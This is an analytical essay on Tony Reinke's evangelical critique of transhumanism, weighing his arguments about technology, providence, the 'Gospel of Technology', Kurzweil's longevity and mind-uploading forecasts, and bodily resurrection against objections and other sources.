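# Tony Reinke's critique of transhumanism, Silicon Valley ambition and technological immortality

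## Reinke's view of technology and what transhumanists hope for

Tony Reinke is an American evangelical writer and a senior teacher at Desiring God, the ministry that the pastor John Piper founded. He trained as a journalist, converted at 22 and, according to Desiring God's *Tony Reinke Profile*, has written seven books, three of them about faith and innovation. In the broadest of the three, published in 2022, he defends human invention at length but rejects the hope that it will save anyone from death.

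Transhumanists hold a version of that hope. They believe people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. Some hope for radical life extension, which means slowing or reversing ageing so that people's biological bodies last far beyond today's lifespans. Others hope for mind uploading, the proposed copying or transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Many also expect a singularity. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did most to popularise the word, uses it to mean the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond prediction. A person can hold one of these hopes without the others, so someone who wants a drug against ageing may not want to upload their mind.

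Reinke (2024) defines transhumanism more narrowly. In *The Impact of Technology on the Christian Life*, an interview with the C.S. Lewis Institute, he described it as the belief that a person is basically consciousness. On this view, the body, which catches viruses and breaks bones, is baggage, and the goal is to move the consciousness out of it and into the cloud. This is a fair description of what uploading promises, but it fits poorly with transhumanists who want to keep their bodies and have doctors repair them for centuries.

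Reinke also defines the singularity differently from Kurzweil. In *We're Thinking about Technology All Wrong*, a January 2022 podcast interview, he described it as the moment when computers "collectively awaken into one unified, autonomous consciousness". He called this science fiction, citing Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* for the view that nobody had made real progress towards it. AI systems have become vastly more capable since then, but Reinke's definition requires machines to be conscious, and better performance does not establish whether they are. Kurzweil defines the singularity by how machines change human life, so it could happen in his sense without happening in Reinke's.

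### Technology as amplified power

Reinke comes from a family of inventors. His grandfather and his grandfather's brothers held three dozen patents, and irrigation sprinklers across the American Midwest still carry the family name. In his 2022 book, *God, Technology, and the Christian Life*, Reinke starts with these men and then turns to his own future, which he seems to view without alarm. He expects to see commercial flights to the moon. He says he may someday be "biologically linked to a superprocessor" and could live another century if longevity forecasters are right.

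In the podcast interview, Reinke defines technology as "the making and using of a technique to amplify native human powers". The book gives a shorter definition, "applied science and amplified power". Technique matters in both because a tool does little for someone who lacks the skill to use it.

He illustrates the point, in the book and in both interviews, with the fight between David and Goliath in 1 Samuel 17, which he tells as a duel between two technologists. Goliath wears bronze armour and carries a spear and a javelin, equipment for fighting several men at close quarters. King Saul offers David his own armour and sword. David tries them on but takes them off because he has never practised with them. He knows how to use a sling, which concentrates the energy of his arm in a single stone and works at a distance. Reinke calls David a sniper and, at that range, the better technologist.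 Some Christians use the story to set faith against technology, and Reinke answers that David had both. He adds that the weapons are only "footnotes" to a story about whose God wins.

Reinke intends his definition to cover almost everything people make, including slings, sprinklers and microprocessors. He tells the history of technology as one story in which people harness oxen, then engines, and then build machines that run with little human input. A transhumanist could accept this definition as it stands, which is awkward for a critic of transhumanism. If every tool amplifies a native power, amplification cannot be what is wrong with transhumanist projects.

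### God as the source of invention

Reinke calls himself a tech optimist, but he places his optimism in "the God who governs every square inch of Silicon Valley", not in human beings. This optimism is unusual because it is compatible with predicting disaster, and Reinke does expect the human story of technology to end badly.

Part of Reinke's case is that inventors discover and recombine what God has already put in nature. In a seminary lecture, *Where Does Technology Come From?* (Desiring God, 2024), he discusses Deuteronomy 8, where Moses tells the Israelites that the promised land has iron in its rocks and copper in its hills, along with water, grain and olives. Reinke concludes that God stocked the ground with Israel's future tools in mind, and he says the same of the lithium that prospectors recently found under a volcano on the border of Nevada and Oregon. Elsewhere he applies the idea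 to the sixty elements in a smartphone and to electricity, which Benjamin Franklin found in lightning rather than invented.

This rests on the doctrine of providence, the Christian teaching that God sustains and governs everything that happens. In a Reformation21 review that shares the book's title, *God, Technology, and the Christian Life*, Ty Clark quotes the book's fuller statement that God is the primary but remote cause of every human action, and the human agent is the secondary and near cause. The Gospel Coalition quotes a related passage in which Reinke says that God usually governs people through what they already want. Sword makers want to be sword makers, and God governs them through that desire without overriding it.

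Reinke also counts nine ways in which God limits what people can invent. In interviews he has mentioned natural laws and economic pressures, and he treats the scattering of peoples at the Tower of Babel as a further check. Because cultures differ, one may welcome facial recognition while another refuses it. In the C.S. Lewis Institute interview he said, without giving a source for either figure, that about 95 percent of Silicon Valley start-ups fail within five years and about 97 percent of US patents never earn a profit.

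Even if the figures are right, they support Reinke's argument less than he thinks. A patented device can work well even if nobody wants to buy it, so commercial failure is a poor measure of what creation permits. An atheist would explain the same figures by competition and bad luck. A high overall failure rate also doesn't show whether a particular project, such as a treatment that slows ageing, will fail.

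The book contains a stronger form of the claim, which Clark quotes. If God did not want people to discover something, Reinke writes, "he simply didn't code it into the pattern of his creation". By this reasoning, if researchers find a way to slow ageing, God coded that possibility into the world. Reinke therefore cannot use the limits on invention to rule out life extension in advance.

### Inventors who do not believe

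Most people who build powerful technology are not Christians, and Reinke uses the doctrine of common grace to explain why their work might still come from God. This Reformed doctrine holds that God gives skills and benefits to believers and unbelievers alike. In *Is Technology Holy or Worldly?*, the podcast episode that marked the book's release, Reinke traces the idea to John Calvin, the sixteenth-century French reformer. In Reinke's account, Calvin held that the Holy Spirit who brings people to faith also causes scientific discovery among unbelievers. Abraham Kuyper, a Dutch theologian and prime minister, revived the idea during the burst of invention between 1863 and 1913, which brought electric light, cars, aircraft and radio.

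Reinke theorizes that the slaughter of two world wars and the atomic bomb led theologians to lose their hold on common grace and speak of technology mainly as domination. He offers this as a broad impression of a century of Protestant thought and does not document it in the interviews. His example is C.S. Lewis. Reinke shares Lewis's objection to the impulse to evade death by science, and praises his 1945 novel *That Hideous Strength* as a prophetic attack on it. But he rejects Lewis's gloom about technology, complaining that Lewis struggled to see anything in it that glorified God.

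Reinke's biblical evidence for common grace begins in Genesis 4. Cain murders his brother, and God puts a mark on him so that nobody will kill him in return. Cain's descendants later start livestock herding, music and metalworking. Reinke infers that God spared Cain for the sake of these industries. Genesis does not state this motive, but even without it, the text openly credits the first industries to a murderer's descendants.

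Isaiah 54:16 matters more to him. In that verse, God declares that he has created the smith who forges a weapon and the "ravager" who destroys with it. In Crossway's *Innovation Exists by God’s Design*, an extract from the book, Reinke points out that the Old Testament uses the Hebrew verb for "create", *bara*, only for acts of God. He concludes that God creates makers, including harmful ones, and applies this to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Musk has described working 80 to 90 hours a week, and Reinke says God made him to work like that, whether he is after money or prestige.

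In Isaiah, the verse reassures Israel, since the next line promises that no weapon forged against Israel will succeed. Reinke stretches it from ancient weapon-smiths to every inventor in every field. That is reasonable for someone who already believes in providence, which covers software engineers as well as smiths, but for anyone else the verse is weak support for his argument. It also doesn't make the inventions good, and Reinke says outright that God creates some makers for "gross and ravenous purposes". In his view, a laboratory working on immortality would exist by divine appointment but could still be an expression of human pride.

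Clark argues that if God has settled in advance what people will invent, it is hard to avoid the implication that their sins are inevitable too. He also objects that Reinke confines ethics to how a technology is used and so excuses its developers. Reinke does write that he finds it hard to imagine a technology that people could not use for both good and evil. The tar that sealed Noah's ark also held together the Tower of Babel. Clark replies that inventions change how people live regardless of anyone's intentions, citing air conditioning, which drew people off their porches and indoors.

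Reinke has a partial answer to Clark's first objection. He insists that people remain accountable for what they choose, and says that although no sparrow falls apart from God's will, a pile of dead sparrows under a wind turbine calls for an investigation. The second objection is more serious. If a technology's moral character depends almost wholly on its use, Reinke cannot easily say that uploading is wrong in itself. He would have to show that the aim behind it is wrong, or that it rests on a mistake about what a person is.

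### Between two camps

In the book's first chapter, Reinke divides responses to modern technology into two camps. Religious pessimists see it as a rebuilt Babel, a work of united human rebellion that God will eventually burn down, so logically they should join the Amish outside the city. "Darwinists and posthumanists" expect humans and machines to merge and exist forever in a kind of human-made heaven. Reinke disagrees with both camps, and thinks the pessimists forget that God governs Silicon Valley while the utopians imagine they can do without him.

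Reinke's portrait of the utopians is a composite. To convey the technology they embrace, he quotes Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, on machines "stitching together all the minds of the living". By Reinke's own account, Kelly reports a religious conversion and borrowed his sparing use of gadgets from the Amish. Kelly is one of nine figures whom Reinke brings into conversation. The others are Calvin, the Victorian preacher Charles Spurgeon, Kuyper, the Dutch theologian Herman Bavinck, the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, the American writer Wendell Berry, Musk, and the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. Kurzweil is not among them. Harari predicts technologically enhanced superhumans, but Reinke classes him as a dystopian who wants to shake his readers. This selection of figures suits the book's aim of persuading Christians to drop twelve "myths" about technology, such as the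 belief that God has nothing to do with its improvement. It is less suited to a debate with people who have argued at length for defeating death.

Reinke objects to a trust in technology that he calls the "Gospel of Technology", the belief that human invention can deliver what Christians expect from Christ. He does not ask engineers to stop their work. In Christianity Today's *I Write Algorithms for a Living. God Doesn’t Want Me to Quit* (2023), Collin Prather, a data scientist, quotes Reinke's sentence "Human innovation is a wonderful gift but a disappointing god." Prather read Reinke's book while he was disillusioned with his career, and he came away wanting to look harder for God in his work.

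Reinke has one argument for this that does not begin from scripture. Plasterer (2024), in *Technology in the Light of Providence*, reports him as saying that early innovators expected technology to remove the need for God, but that it has left people more exposed to dangers such as identity theft and nuclear annihilation. The examples are real, but they leave out the infections and famines that technology has made rarer. A transhumanist could accept both examples and ask for better safeguards.

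Clark asks when optimism about technology becomes sinful, and thinks Reinke struggles to say. Reinke does answer in principle, saying that it becomes sinful when people stop thanking God for their tools and start relying on the tools to save them. But this is hard to apply, because the difference may not be visible from outside. Reinke's criticism applies to a patient who takes an anti-ageing drug believing that medicine will eventually spare her from dying, but not to one who takes the same drug with gratitude for some extra years.

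## Silicon Valley and the hope of salvation through technology

In the fourth chapter of his book, Reinke compares two gospels. In the Christian gospel, people have rebelled against God and need him to rescue them. In the Gospel of Technology, Reinke writes, "there is no fall of man, only impediments to the rise of man". People who believe it want control over their bodies, their life spans and their potential, and they expect invention to remove whatever stops them.

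Reinke argues that people need deliverance from dangers such as war, disease and death. Their tools do protect them from some of these dangers, and they give the tools the credit. In time, he says, the trust they owe to God passes to the tools and then to the people who make them. In a C.S. Lewis Institute interview recorded in November 2023, he described Americans with smartphones, heated houses and a hospital five minutes away. He said they rely on these things and feel sure of them until those things let them down.

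In the podcast review *God, Technology and the Christian Life by Tony Reinke*, Terence quotes an example from the book. Ancient sailors made sacrifices before a voyage and, if they got home, put on wreaths and went to thank the gods in the nearest temple. Steamships made the crossing safer and so, in a phrase Reinke borrows, "killed all gratitude in the hearts of sailors". The example illustrates well how people shift credit to a machine, but it doesn't show sailors losing trust in Reinke's God, because they had been thanking gods he believes do not exist.

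The weakest step in Reinke's argument is the one from crediting technology to worshipping it. A patient can rely on a surgeon without believing that the surgeon can abolish death. Reinke uses gratitude to tell the difference. In Crossway's *Will the Next Tech Upgrade Satisfy the Longings of Your Heart?*, an extract from the book, he says that Christians can adopt any innovation for which they can honestly thank God. This test may help a Christian decide whether to buy something, but an atheist fails it automatically, however modest her hopes for medicine. Accusing her of worshipping technology therefore amounts to accusing her of being an atheist.

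Reinke also argues that tools cannot satisfy anyone. He quotes Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* co-founder, who admits that endless upgrades "make holes in our heart". Nobody missed smartphones before they existed, and now people get angry when the network is slow. Kelly celebrates this discontent because it drives people to invent. Reinke sees it as evidence for his view, and compares buying the next gadget to stopping holes with Silly Putty. Collin Prather, a data scientist who reviewed the book for Christianity Today, offers some support by describing experienced technologists who ask for help with their disillusionment and unhappiness on Hacker News, a forum popular with founders and developers.

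I'd expect similar posts from lawyers.

Disillusionment is common in demanding careers, and it doesn't show that anything else would fill the holes Kelly describes. Reinke takes the claim that something else would from the prophet Jeremiah, who compares substitutes for God to cracked water tanks. A reader who doubts Jeremiah could settle for Kelly's conclusion instead.

### Chariots, copper and tar

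Reinke finds the transfer of trust in Psalm 20, where the singers contrast people who trust in chariots and horses with those who trust in God. Center for Faith and Culture's *A Review of ‘God, Technology, and the Christian Life’ by Tony Reinke* (2022), by the pastor Jeff Mingee, explains that Israelites sang it on their way to fight better-equipped enemies. They were presumably armed themselves, so the psalm lets Reinke object to trusting a weapon without objecting to its use.

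In Deuteronomy 8, after the promise of iron and copper, Moses warns the Israelites that they may credit their wealth to their own strength once they have built good houses and grown rich. Reinke applies this warning to churchgoers as well as to Silicon Valley. By his account, a Christian who uses thousands of inventions a day and never thinks of God has already gone some way towards accepting the Gospel of Technology.

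Reinke's reading of Babel is more adventurous. In Genesis 11, people settle on a plain, learn to bake bricks, and use tar as mortar to build a city and a tower. Reinke disagrees with the many Christians who conclude that God dislikes cities or ambitious engineering. He says God scattered the builders because he wanted a hundred thousand cities instead of one, and that God opposed the belief that "We can construct a way of salvation that is godless."

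Reinke conjectures that the builders waterproofed their tower to save themselves from another flood like Noah's, which they expected God to send. The church course notes *A Biblical Theology of Technology, Pt 1* quote his retelling, in which the builders stand on the roof, shake a fist at the sky and shout, "Good luck washing us away now!"

The tar gives him some evidence, since Noah also used tar to seal the ark. The Hebrew words for tar differ in the Noah and Babel stories, but First Things' *True and False Arks* connects them through the basket that carried the infant Moses. In Exodus, the basket has the same Hebrew name as Noah's ark and is coated with a substance that has the same name as the tar at Babel.

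But the builders may have used tar simply because it was an ordinary building material. Paul Seely's *The Date of the Tower of Babel and Some Theological Implications* (2001) identifies the tower as very probably a ziggurat, a stepped temple tower, and dates it by its baked brick and asphalt, a method that assumes these materials were in ordinary use at some period. In Genesis, the builders say they want to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. They don't mention a flood, and God had already promised not to send another, although rebels might not have believed him.

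Reinke does call his idea a theory, and biblical scholars disagree about the story. Middleton (2022), in *The Deceptive Simplicity of Babel*, mentions one scholar who challenged nearly every previous reading and another who then criticised him. But Reinke's argument depends on the flood more than he acknowledges. If the builders feared a flood, the tower was a device for escaping God's judgement, and it makes a good model for the Gospel of Technology. Without that fear, they wanted fame and unity, which may be pride but is not an attempt at salvation.

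### What Musk and Harari believe

Elon Musk is Reinke's great example of an inventor whom God creates but who ignores God. The profile in Reinke's book mentions Musk's plan to colonise Mars and his belief that people probably live in a computer simulation. It also reports that when asked in 2013 whether science and religion can coexist, he answered "Probably not." On a podcast in December 2025, according to LADbible, Musk said "I believe this universe came from something" and suggested that God might be running it as a simulation.

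In the 2023 interview, Reinke attributed to Musk, without giving a source, the idea that "we are brains in a vat" and that everything people see and touch is a kind of mirage. The phrase comes from a thought experiment in philosophy in which a scientist keeps a brain alive in a tank and feeds it false experiences. Musk's best-known remarks are about simulation. Evangelicals Now's *Elon Musk, a simulation universe* quotes him as saying "We are most likely in a simulation", and reports that he puts the chance that this is wrong at one in billions.

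The brain in the tank and the simulated universe are different ideas. The brain in the tank is a real organ in a real world, and only its experiences are false. In a simulated universe, brains and bodies could all be part of the same program, so a person's body would be as real as their thoughts. Neither idea implies that a person is nothing but consciousness, which is the belief Reinke wanted to criticise. It is also odd that he treats simulation theory as godless, since it requires a designer outside the universe. *Are you praying to a videogame God?* (2023), an article in a philosophy and theology journal, concludes that simulation theory undermines the materialism it starts from.

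Musk cares a great deal about consciousness. He told an interviewer that his religion is "one of curiosity" and that he wants to increase the number of conscious beings by building a self-sustaining city on Mars (Fortune, 2024). But the city would need people with bodies, who need air, food and shelter.

Reinke has a better argument about Mars, which he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan favoured spreading to other planets, which might protect humanity against an asteroid, but he warned that people would carry their violence and selfishness with them.

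Reinke takes two "new religions" from Harari. Under techno-humanism, people use genetic engineering and computing power to turn themselves into superhumans. Under dataism, authority belongs to whatever processes data best, which used to be human beings and will soon be AI. Briggs, in *The New Religion Of Dataism*, quotes Harari's account of extreme dataists, who regard organisms as "little more than biochemical algorithms" and want humanity to build an all-encompassing data system and merge into it. Techno-humanism fits the Gospel of Technology fairly well because it promises people a better life, but dataism fits badly because its believers expect human beings to lose their importance.

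Harari is also describing these beliefs, a point Reinke sometimes blurs. Wagoner (2023), in *Yuval Harari*, quotes Harari's line that nobody need wait for the Second Coming to overcome death, because "A couple of geeks in a lab can do it." In his own interview, Reinke used almost the same line, with the geeks in Silicon Valley, to summarize what transhumanists trust, but Harari's provocative sentence is poor evidence of what engineers believe.

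### Whether AI rests on transhumanism

Reinke's most ambitious historical claim in the 2023 interview was that AI as a whole "is built from a transhumanistic worldview", but he offered no historical evidence for it.

The early history of artificial intelligence suggests that the field did not begin as a search for salvation. Beth Singler, an anthropologist of AI, says in Reform's *In Bot we trust* (2024) that the term arrived in the 1950s, at a conference of mathematicians and cybernetics specialists. The organisers of that meeting, at Dartmouth College in 1956, hoped to describe intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines that could use language and solve problems, and did not propose that people could escape the body.

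Transhumanists have shaped some of the industry's goals, but only decades after the research began. Nick Bostrom, whom Christian Research Institute's *The AI Doc* calls a transhumanist philosopher, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and many people in the industry read it. Kurzweil went to work on language software at Google. Musk has said that human beings "must merge with machines" to survive the threat from AI, as Russell Moore recalls in a Christianity Today column (2025).

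A more defensible version of Reinke's claim is that many AI researchers assume, like anyone who hopes to upload a mind, that intelligence does not need living tissue. But an engineer can build a machine that reasons without believing that people are nothing more than reasoning.

Even if transhumanists had invented AI, that would not settle what AI does or whether Christians should use it. A radiologist who uses AI to find a tumour is caring for a patient's body, whatever the programmer believed about bodies. Reinke ought to agree, because he credits metalworking to the descendants of Cain, a murderer. Earlier in his answer, he made the more modest claim that AI can shape how its users think about being human "if you're not careful". That could be true whoever invented AI, but he would need evidence about users to show it.

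### The 2022 forecast

When Reinke called the singularity science fiction in January 2022, he was referring to both machine consciousness and machine creativity. He said in the Crossway podcast that the awakened computers would have "a new creativity beyond what the human engineers put into it". Citing Erik Larson, he called AI of this kind "at best a scientific unknown".

He has turned out to be wrong about creativity. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. OpenAI (October 2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*,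 also published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. The engineers could not have put these proofs into the models, because nobody knew them.

Reinke describes human invention as the recombining of earlier inventions. If he answered that the models only recombined mathematics people had already written, that would not distinguish them from human inventors such as his grandfather.

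The proofs don't show that computers have awakened into a single consciousness. Rival companies still run separate models, so this part of his forecast stands. His book was more cautious than the podcast. In its first chapter he wrote that computers and robots were perhaps on a path towards improving themselves without human help.

### Technologists who deny having a religion

Many secular technologists would reject the word "gospel". They don't pray to their computers, and they change their minds when a product fails. If relying on something for help makes it a god, then everyone has hundreds of gods, which weakens the accusation.

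Reinke can point to the religious language some Silicon Valley leaders use. Christianity Today reports that Masayoshi Son of SoftBank expects artificial superintelligence to become "Super Wisdom" and that Sam Altman of OpenAI speaks of "the glorious future". Reinke's comparison of Silicon Valley to religion doesn't depend on Christian belief, since Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain who does not believe in God, also makes it. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein finds digital deities, moral codes and threats of damnation in the industry. In Publishers Weekly's *A Humanist's View on Faith in Technology*, he calls the industry's outlook a "largely secular gospel".

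But a resemblance to religion doesn't make a prediction false. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind at the time, predicted that advanced AI would "cure all diseases", and people can check whether it does. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose hopes include the defeat of most diseases, was describing a future "if everything goes right with AI", according to the National Catholic Reporter. This is a forecast. It may be wildly optimistic, but Reinke would have to show that Amodei expects more from medicine than it can provide.

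### Christians who expect more from technology

A different challenge comes from believers who think God may use technology in redeeming the world. Members of the Christian Transhumanist Association believe that Christ calls people to help renew creation, including by working against illness and death. Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, argued in a 2015 essay for *First Things* that God works through people to build the kingdom of heaven on earth, and that people can achieve part of it now.

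The hope of salvation through technology has precedents. Mockingbird's *Transhumanism* (2017) quotes the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn on Christians since the Middle Ages who hoped to bring about the resurrection through science. *Theology and Technology*, in the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, describes the historian David Noble's argument that the ninth-century theologian Erigena counted the mechanical arts among the gifts God gave people when he made them in his image.

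Reinke's criticism of Babel does not apply to these Christians, because they are not trying to save themselves without God. His better reply comes from his doctrine of common grace. At the book's launch, Reinke explained that God has one plan for the growth of society and industry, which includes technology, and another for saving people through Christ. Bjork (2020) gives a related reason for keeping technology and salvation apart, which is that humanity's basic problem is that people are dead in relation to their Creator, and no improvement to their biology can fix that.

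A Christian transhumanist could agree that machines don't forgive sins and still think that God wants people to use them against death. Reinke's own examples make this view harder to dismiss. God saved Noah's family with a ship, and Reinke calls the cross, a Roman instrument of torture, the hinge of God's plan of redemption. He could answer that God ordered the ark and turned the cross to a purpose its makers never intended. The dispute would then be over whether God has given people a similar task today, which Reinke's separation of the two plans does not settle by itself.

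### Evangelical readers

Evangelical reviewers mostly liked the book, and several singled out the Gospel of Technology. Prather praised the phrase for naming an unease that Christians often feel but struggle to explain. In *God, Technology, and the Christian Life by Tony Reinke*, the Servants of Grace reviewer found Reinke most persuasive when he compared the two gospels. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer admired him for asking how God relates to technology before asking how people should use it. Neither Prather nor the Gospel Coalition reviewer named a fault.

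Other complaints were mild. Mingee warned that the long lists of takeaways would tire some readers, and the Servants of Grace reviewer called the book dense. Terence's only reservation was that readers may object when Reinke traces harmful technology back to God. These reviewers share most of Reinke's beliefs, so their praise is little evidence of whether his account of the Gospel of Technology would persuade its supposed believers.

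Samuel James, who wrote *Digital Liturgies*, is less optimistic than Reinke. In Clearly Reformed's podcast episode *Technology Is Neither Good, nor Bad, nor Neutral* (2023), which featured both men, the hosts call James a techno-pessimist or perhaps a "realist". Both men think technology can be a gift from God and can also reshape people harmfully. *Digital Liturgies* puts more weight on the reshaping and argues that the internet trains its users in habits of thought, much as a church service trains a congregation. If James is right, thanking God for a smartphone is not enough protection, because a grateful user who expects no salvation from the phone may still pick it up two hundred times a day.

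## Death, mind uploading and the resurrection of the body

The direct reply to Kurzweil is in a short online article from Desiring God, *Can Technology Delete Death?*, not in Reinke's book. The main evidence that Reinke wrote the article is its overlap with the book. It shares lines with a passage on page 183, quoted by the Servants of Grace reviewer, which says that Christians don't rationalize death but tell it to "Go to hell!"

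### Kurzweil's case

Kurzweil thinks death is a tragedy that people have put up with because they could do nothing about it. He expects that to change soon because he believes technology improves exponentially. He says this century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress" than a hundred, in a line that appears in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

His nearest-term prediction is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. Seen & Unseen quotes Aubrey de Grey, another advocate of the idea, who reasons that early treatments don't have to be very good as long as they keep patients alive until better ones arrive. Those would then keep patients alive until the next improvement.

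Kurzweil wrote in his 2024 book that "the most diligent and informed people" would reach this point by around 2030 (quoted in Switzer's *Legendary futurist predicts the end of ageing*). By October 2025, his estimate was roughly 2032, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, and Ynetnews reported the same date in 2026. "I don't guarantee immortality," he said in an interview that Jefferson Public Radio (2025) published, and people would still die in accidents, wars and epidemics.

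Even this is a very optimistic forecast. The Prindle Institute (2024) points out that average life expectancy worldwide has risen from 32 to 72 since 1900, and wonders whether it could double again, to 144. But as Ynetnews explains, the big gains of the twentieth century came largely from vaccines, antibiotics, sanitation and fewer infant deaths. Saving a baby may add seventy years to a life, while curing an 85-year-old's cancer adds far fewer. Most attempts to treat ageing itself are still in cell studies, animal trials or early human research. Friend (2025), in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, describes investors who hope for huge returns from the field, and asks whether the body has already reached its limits.

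Uploading comes later in Kurzweil's timetable. According to Live Forever Club's notes on his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects tiny robots to copy the data in a living person's brain in the early 2040s. People could then keep a backup in case of an accident.

This plan depends on his view of what a person is. Kurzweil (2002), in *Who am I?*, argues that he cannot be any particular collection of molecules because his body keeps replacing them. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes every instant, but the pattern can last for years. If a person is a pattern, perhaps a computer can hold that pattern.

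Kurzweil also explains why religious people resist all this. He says a primary role of traditional religion is "deathist rationalization", or presenting the tragedy of death as a good thing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same accusation in a fable, which Church Life Journal's *The Sacrifice of Sagging Flesh* retells. A dragon eats ten thousand people a day. Spells and armies fail against it, so the authorities organise a daily delivery of victims, and priests begin to preach that being eaten is humankind's calling. The sermons comfort people while nobody can kill the dragon, but they lead to more deaths once somebody might be able to.

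### Whether the upload would be you

Reinke argues that even a perfect upload would not be the whole person, because a person is a soul joined to a physical body and an upload would contain at most the person's thoughts. He compares the uploader to a man escaping through the top hatch of a damaged submarine, then corrects himself and says that what escapes is more like a thumb drive.

Kurzweil unexpectedly lends some support to Reinke's critique. In the 2002 essay, he imagines that someone scans him in his sleep and tells him the next morning that a more durable copy now exists, so nobody needs his old body and brain. He says he "may beg to differ". The copy would remember being Ray Kurzweil, but it would go on to have its own experiences, and destroying the original would be "the end of me".

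But if surgeons replaced his brain a little at a time, the result would be the same as copying him and destroying the original, so gradual replacement should also kill him. Yet his body already replaces its own material all the time, and he seems to survive that. He leaves the puzzle unsolved, and anyone who uploads in order to survive is gambling that it has a solution.

Joho the Blog's *Kurzweil on Self* objects that Kurzweil fallaciously infers from the body's changing particles that the self is merely form. The objection is a good one, because the turnover of molecules shows that a person does not need any particular molecules, but not that a person could do without flesh. A stream can replace all its water but must still be made of water. A defender of uploading could reply that thinking is more like arithmetic, which gives the same result on an abacus as on a laptop. Nobody has settled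 which comparison suits consciousness, and Reinke does not try to. In the C.S. Lewis Institute interview, he appeals to birth, baptism, the Lord's Supper and the resurrection, which is an argument addressed to Christians.

Many Christians believe that after death the soul waits without a body until God raises the dead. If that is right, a person can go without a body for centuries and still be the same person, so the lack of a body cannot by itself show that an upload is not the original person.

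Some uploaders also expect to get a body back. The Gospel Coalition's *What Transhumanism's Hopes Reveal About Our Hearts* (2026) describes a plan in which people exist as code for a while and then move into better bodies, and notes that Kurzweil used the word "resurrection". Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* reports that he predicts in his 2024 book that "we will rebuild our bodies and brains" in the 2040s and 2050s. Reinke's picture of a consciousness that discards the body and lives in a computer forever is only one version of what uploaders hope for.

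Reinke would do better to rest his case on the soul. A technician could load a file of a dead woman's mind into ten robots, and it is hard to see how all ten could be her. A Christian can say that her soul, which God keeps, makes the raised woman the same person, and that a file is not a soul. The Gospels also connect the old body to the new one, since the risen Jesus leaves an empty tomb and still has his wounds. A factory-made body would have no such connection. None of this will persuade anyone who doubts that souls exist, but it gives Christians a reason to treat resurrection and uploading differently. The Gospel Coalition article instead distinguishes them on the grounds that Christians receive resurrection as a gift, while transhumanists try to achieve it.

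### The "new Gnostics"

Reinke calls people who think of themselves as minds trapped in bodies "new Gnostics". The ancient Gnostics were religious groups, many of whom saw the material world as a prison and hoped to escape it through special knowledge. Other Christian writers discuss the same comparison, but not all of them agree with it. The magazine Christ and Pop Culture has published both *Transhumanism Is the New Gnosticism* and *Can Transhumanism Lead Us Back to Orthodoxy?*, which asks whether the accusation is backward.

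The label fits someone who wants to leave the body for good, but it only partly fits Kurzweil, who relies on an artificial pancreas and says it works just like a real one. He does not object to bodily pleasure either. *The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001) predicted a virtual reality that would involve all the senses and include "sexual and sensual encounters" with other people.

Reinke dismisses simulated experience as "fabricated electrical impulses". In the book's first chapter, he says that Christians rebuke Gnosticism and celebrate the material world, citing fresh coffee, hot bread and warm honey. Nobody can feed a hungry neighbour with simulated bread, even if a good enough simulation might taste the same, as Kurzweil might argue.

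Reinke uses Lewis's *That Hideous Strength* to show where contempt for the body leads. In the novel, scientists use tubes to keep the severed, drooling head of an executed murderer alive. "The individual is to become all head," one character explains. Reinke takes this as a forecast of uploading, but the match is loose, because the head is still flesh and would die without its tubes. The novel better illustrates the danger of depending completely on the people who look after the equipment.

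### Endless life as a trap

Reinke cites a secular source, the podcaster Tim Ferriss. Asked whether he would accept the immortality of a demigod, Ferriss said he would only if he could end it whenever he liked. Reinke concludes that immortality controlled by technicians could become a trap. He mentions Prometheus, whom Zeus chained to a rock in Greek myth, and patients who are fully conscious but cannot move or speak.

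This is a strong argument against some kinds of immortality. An uploaded person could not leave the company that owned the servers, and whoever controlled the servers could pause her, copy her or make her suffer. But Ferriss would accept the offer if it came with an exit. Kurzweil's longevity treatments would already have one, since a patient could stop taking them. Many Christians would object to an "escape" button as suicide, but letting old age take its course is different from suicide.

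The resurrected life Reinke hopes for is also endless and has no exit, so endlessness alone cannot be what makes immortality a trap. He makes a better point when he describes people "eternally stuck inside" a fallen world. Genesis 3 supports him here, although he doesn't cite it in the article. After Adam and Eve sin, God keeps them away from the tree of life so that they will not live forever in that condition. Similarly, the subjects of a cruel ruler would have good reason to want him kept from an anti-ageing drug.

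### Death, urgency and Radner

Ferriss also worries that if he were immortal, he would feel "no rush and no compulsion to do many, many things". The philosopher Stephen Cave similarly repeats the saying that death is the source of all our deadlines in an interview with Guernica. Reinke applies this idea to uploading and asks why he would need resolve today if he were going to live forever without a body.

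Many deadlines have nothing to do with one's own death. Children grow up, crops rot, and a friend in pain needs help tonight. The argument is also no objection to a longer life that still ends, and Ferriss says he is "all for extending my functional life span".

Reinke finds a deeper argument about death in the theologian Ephraim Radner's book *A Time to Keep*. Radner thinks that anyone who looks carefully at sex, work, food and family will confront death. People must eat or their bodies will fail, and they raise children who will outlive them. Radner thinks people see life as it is from the vantage point of death, and that life without death is "inhumane and leads to inhumanity".

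But Christians also expect to live without death, so if Radner's sentence is true of every deathless life, it is true of the resurrection. Jesus adds to the difficulty in Luke 20, where he says that people who rise from the dead do not marry, because they can no longer die. Reinke complains that transhumanists deprive sexuality and reproduction of their value, yet the resurrection he hopes for seems to end both.

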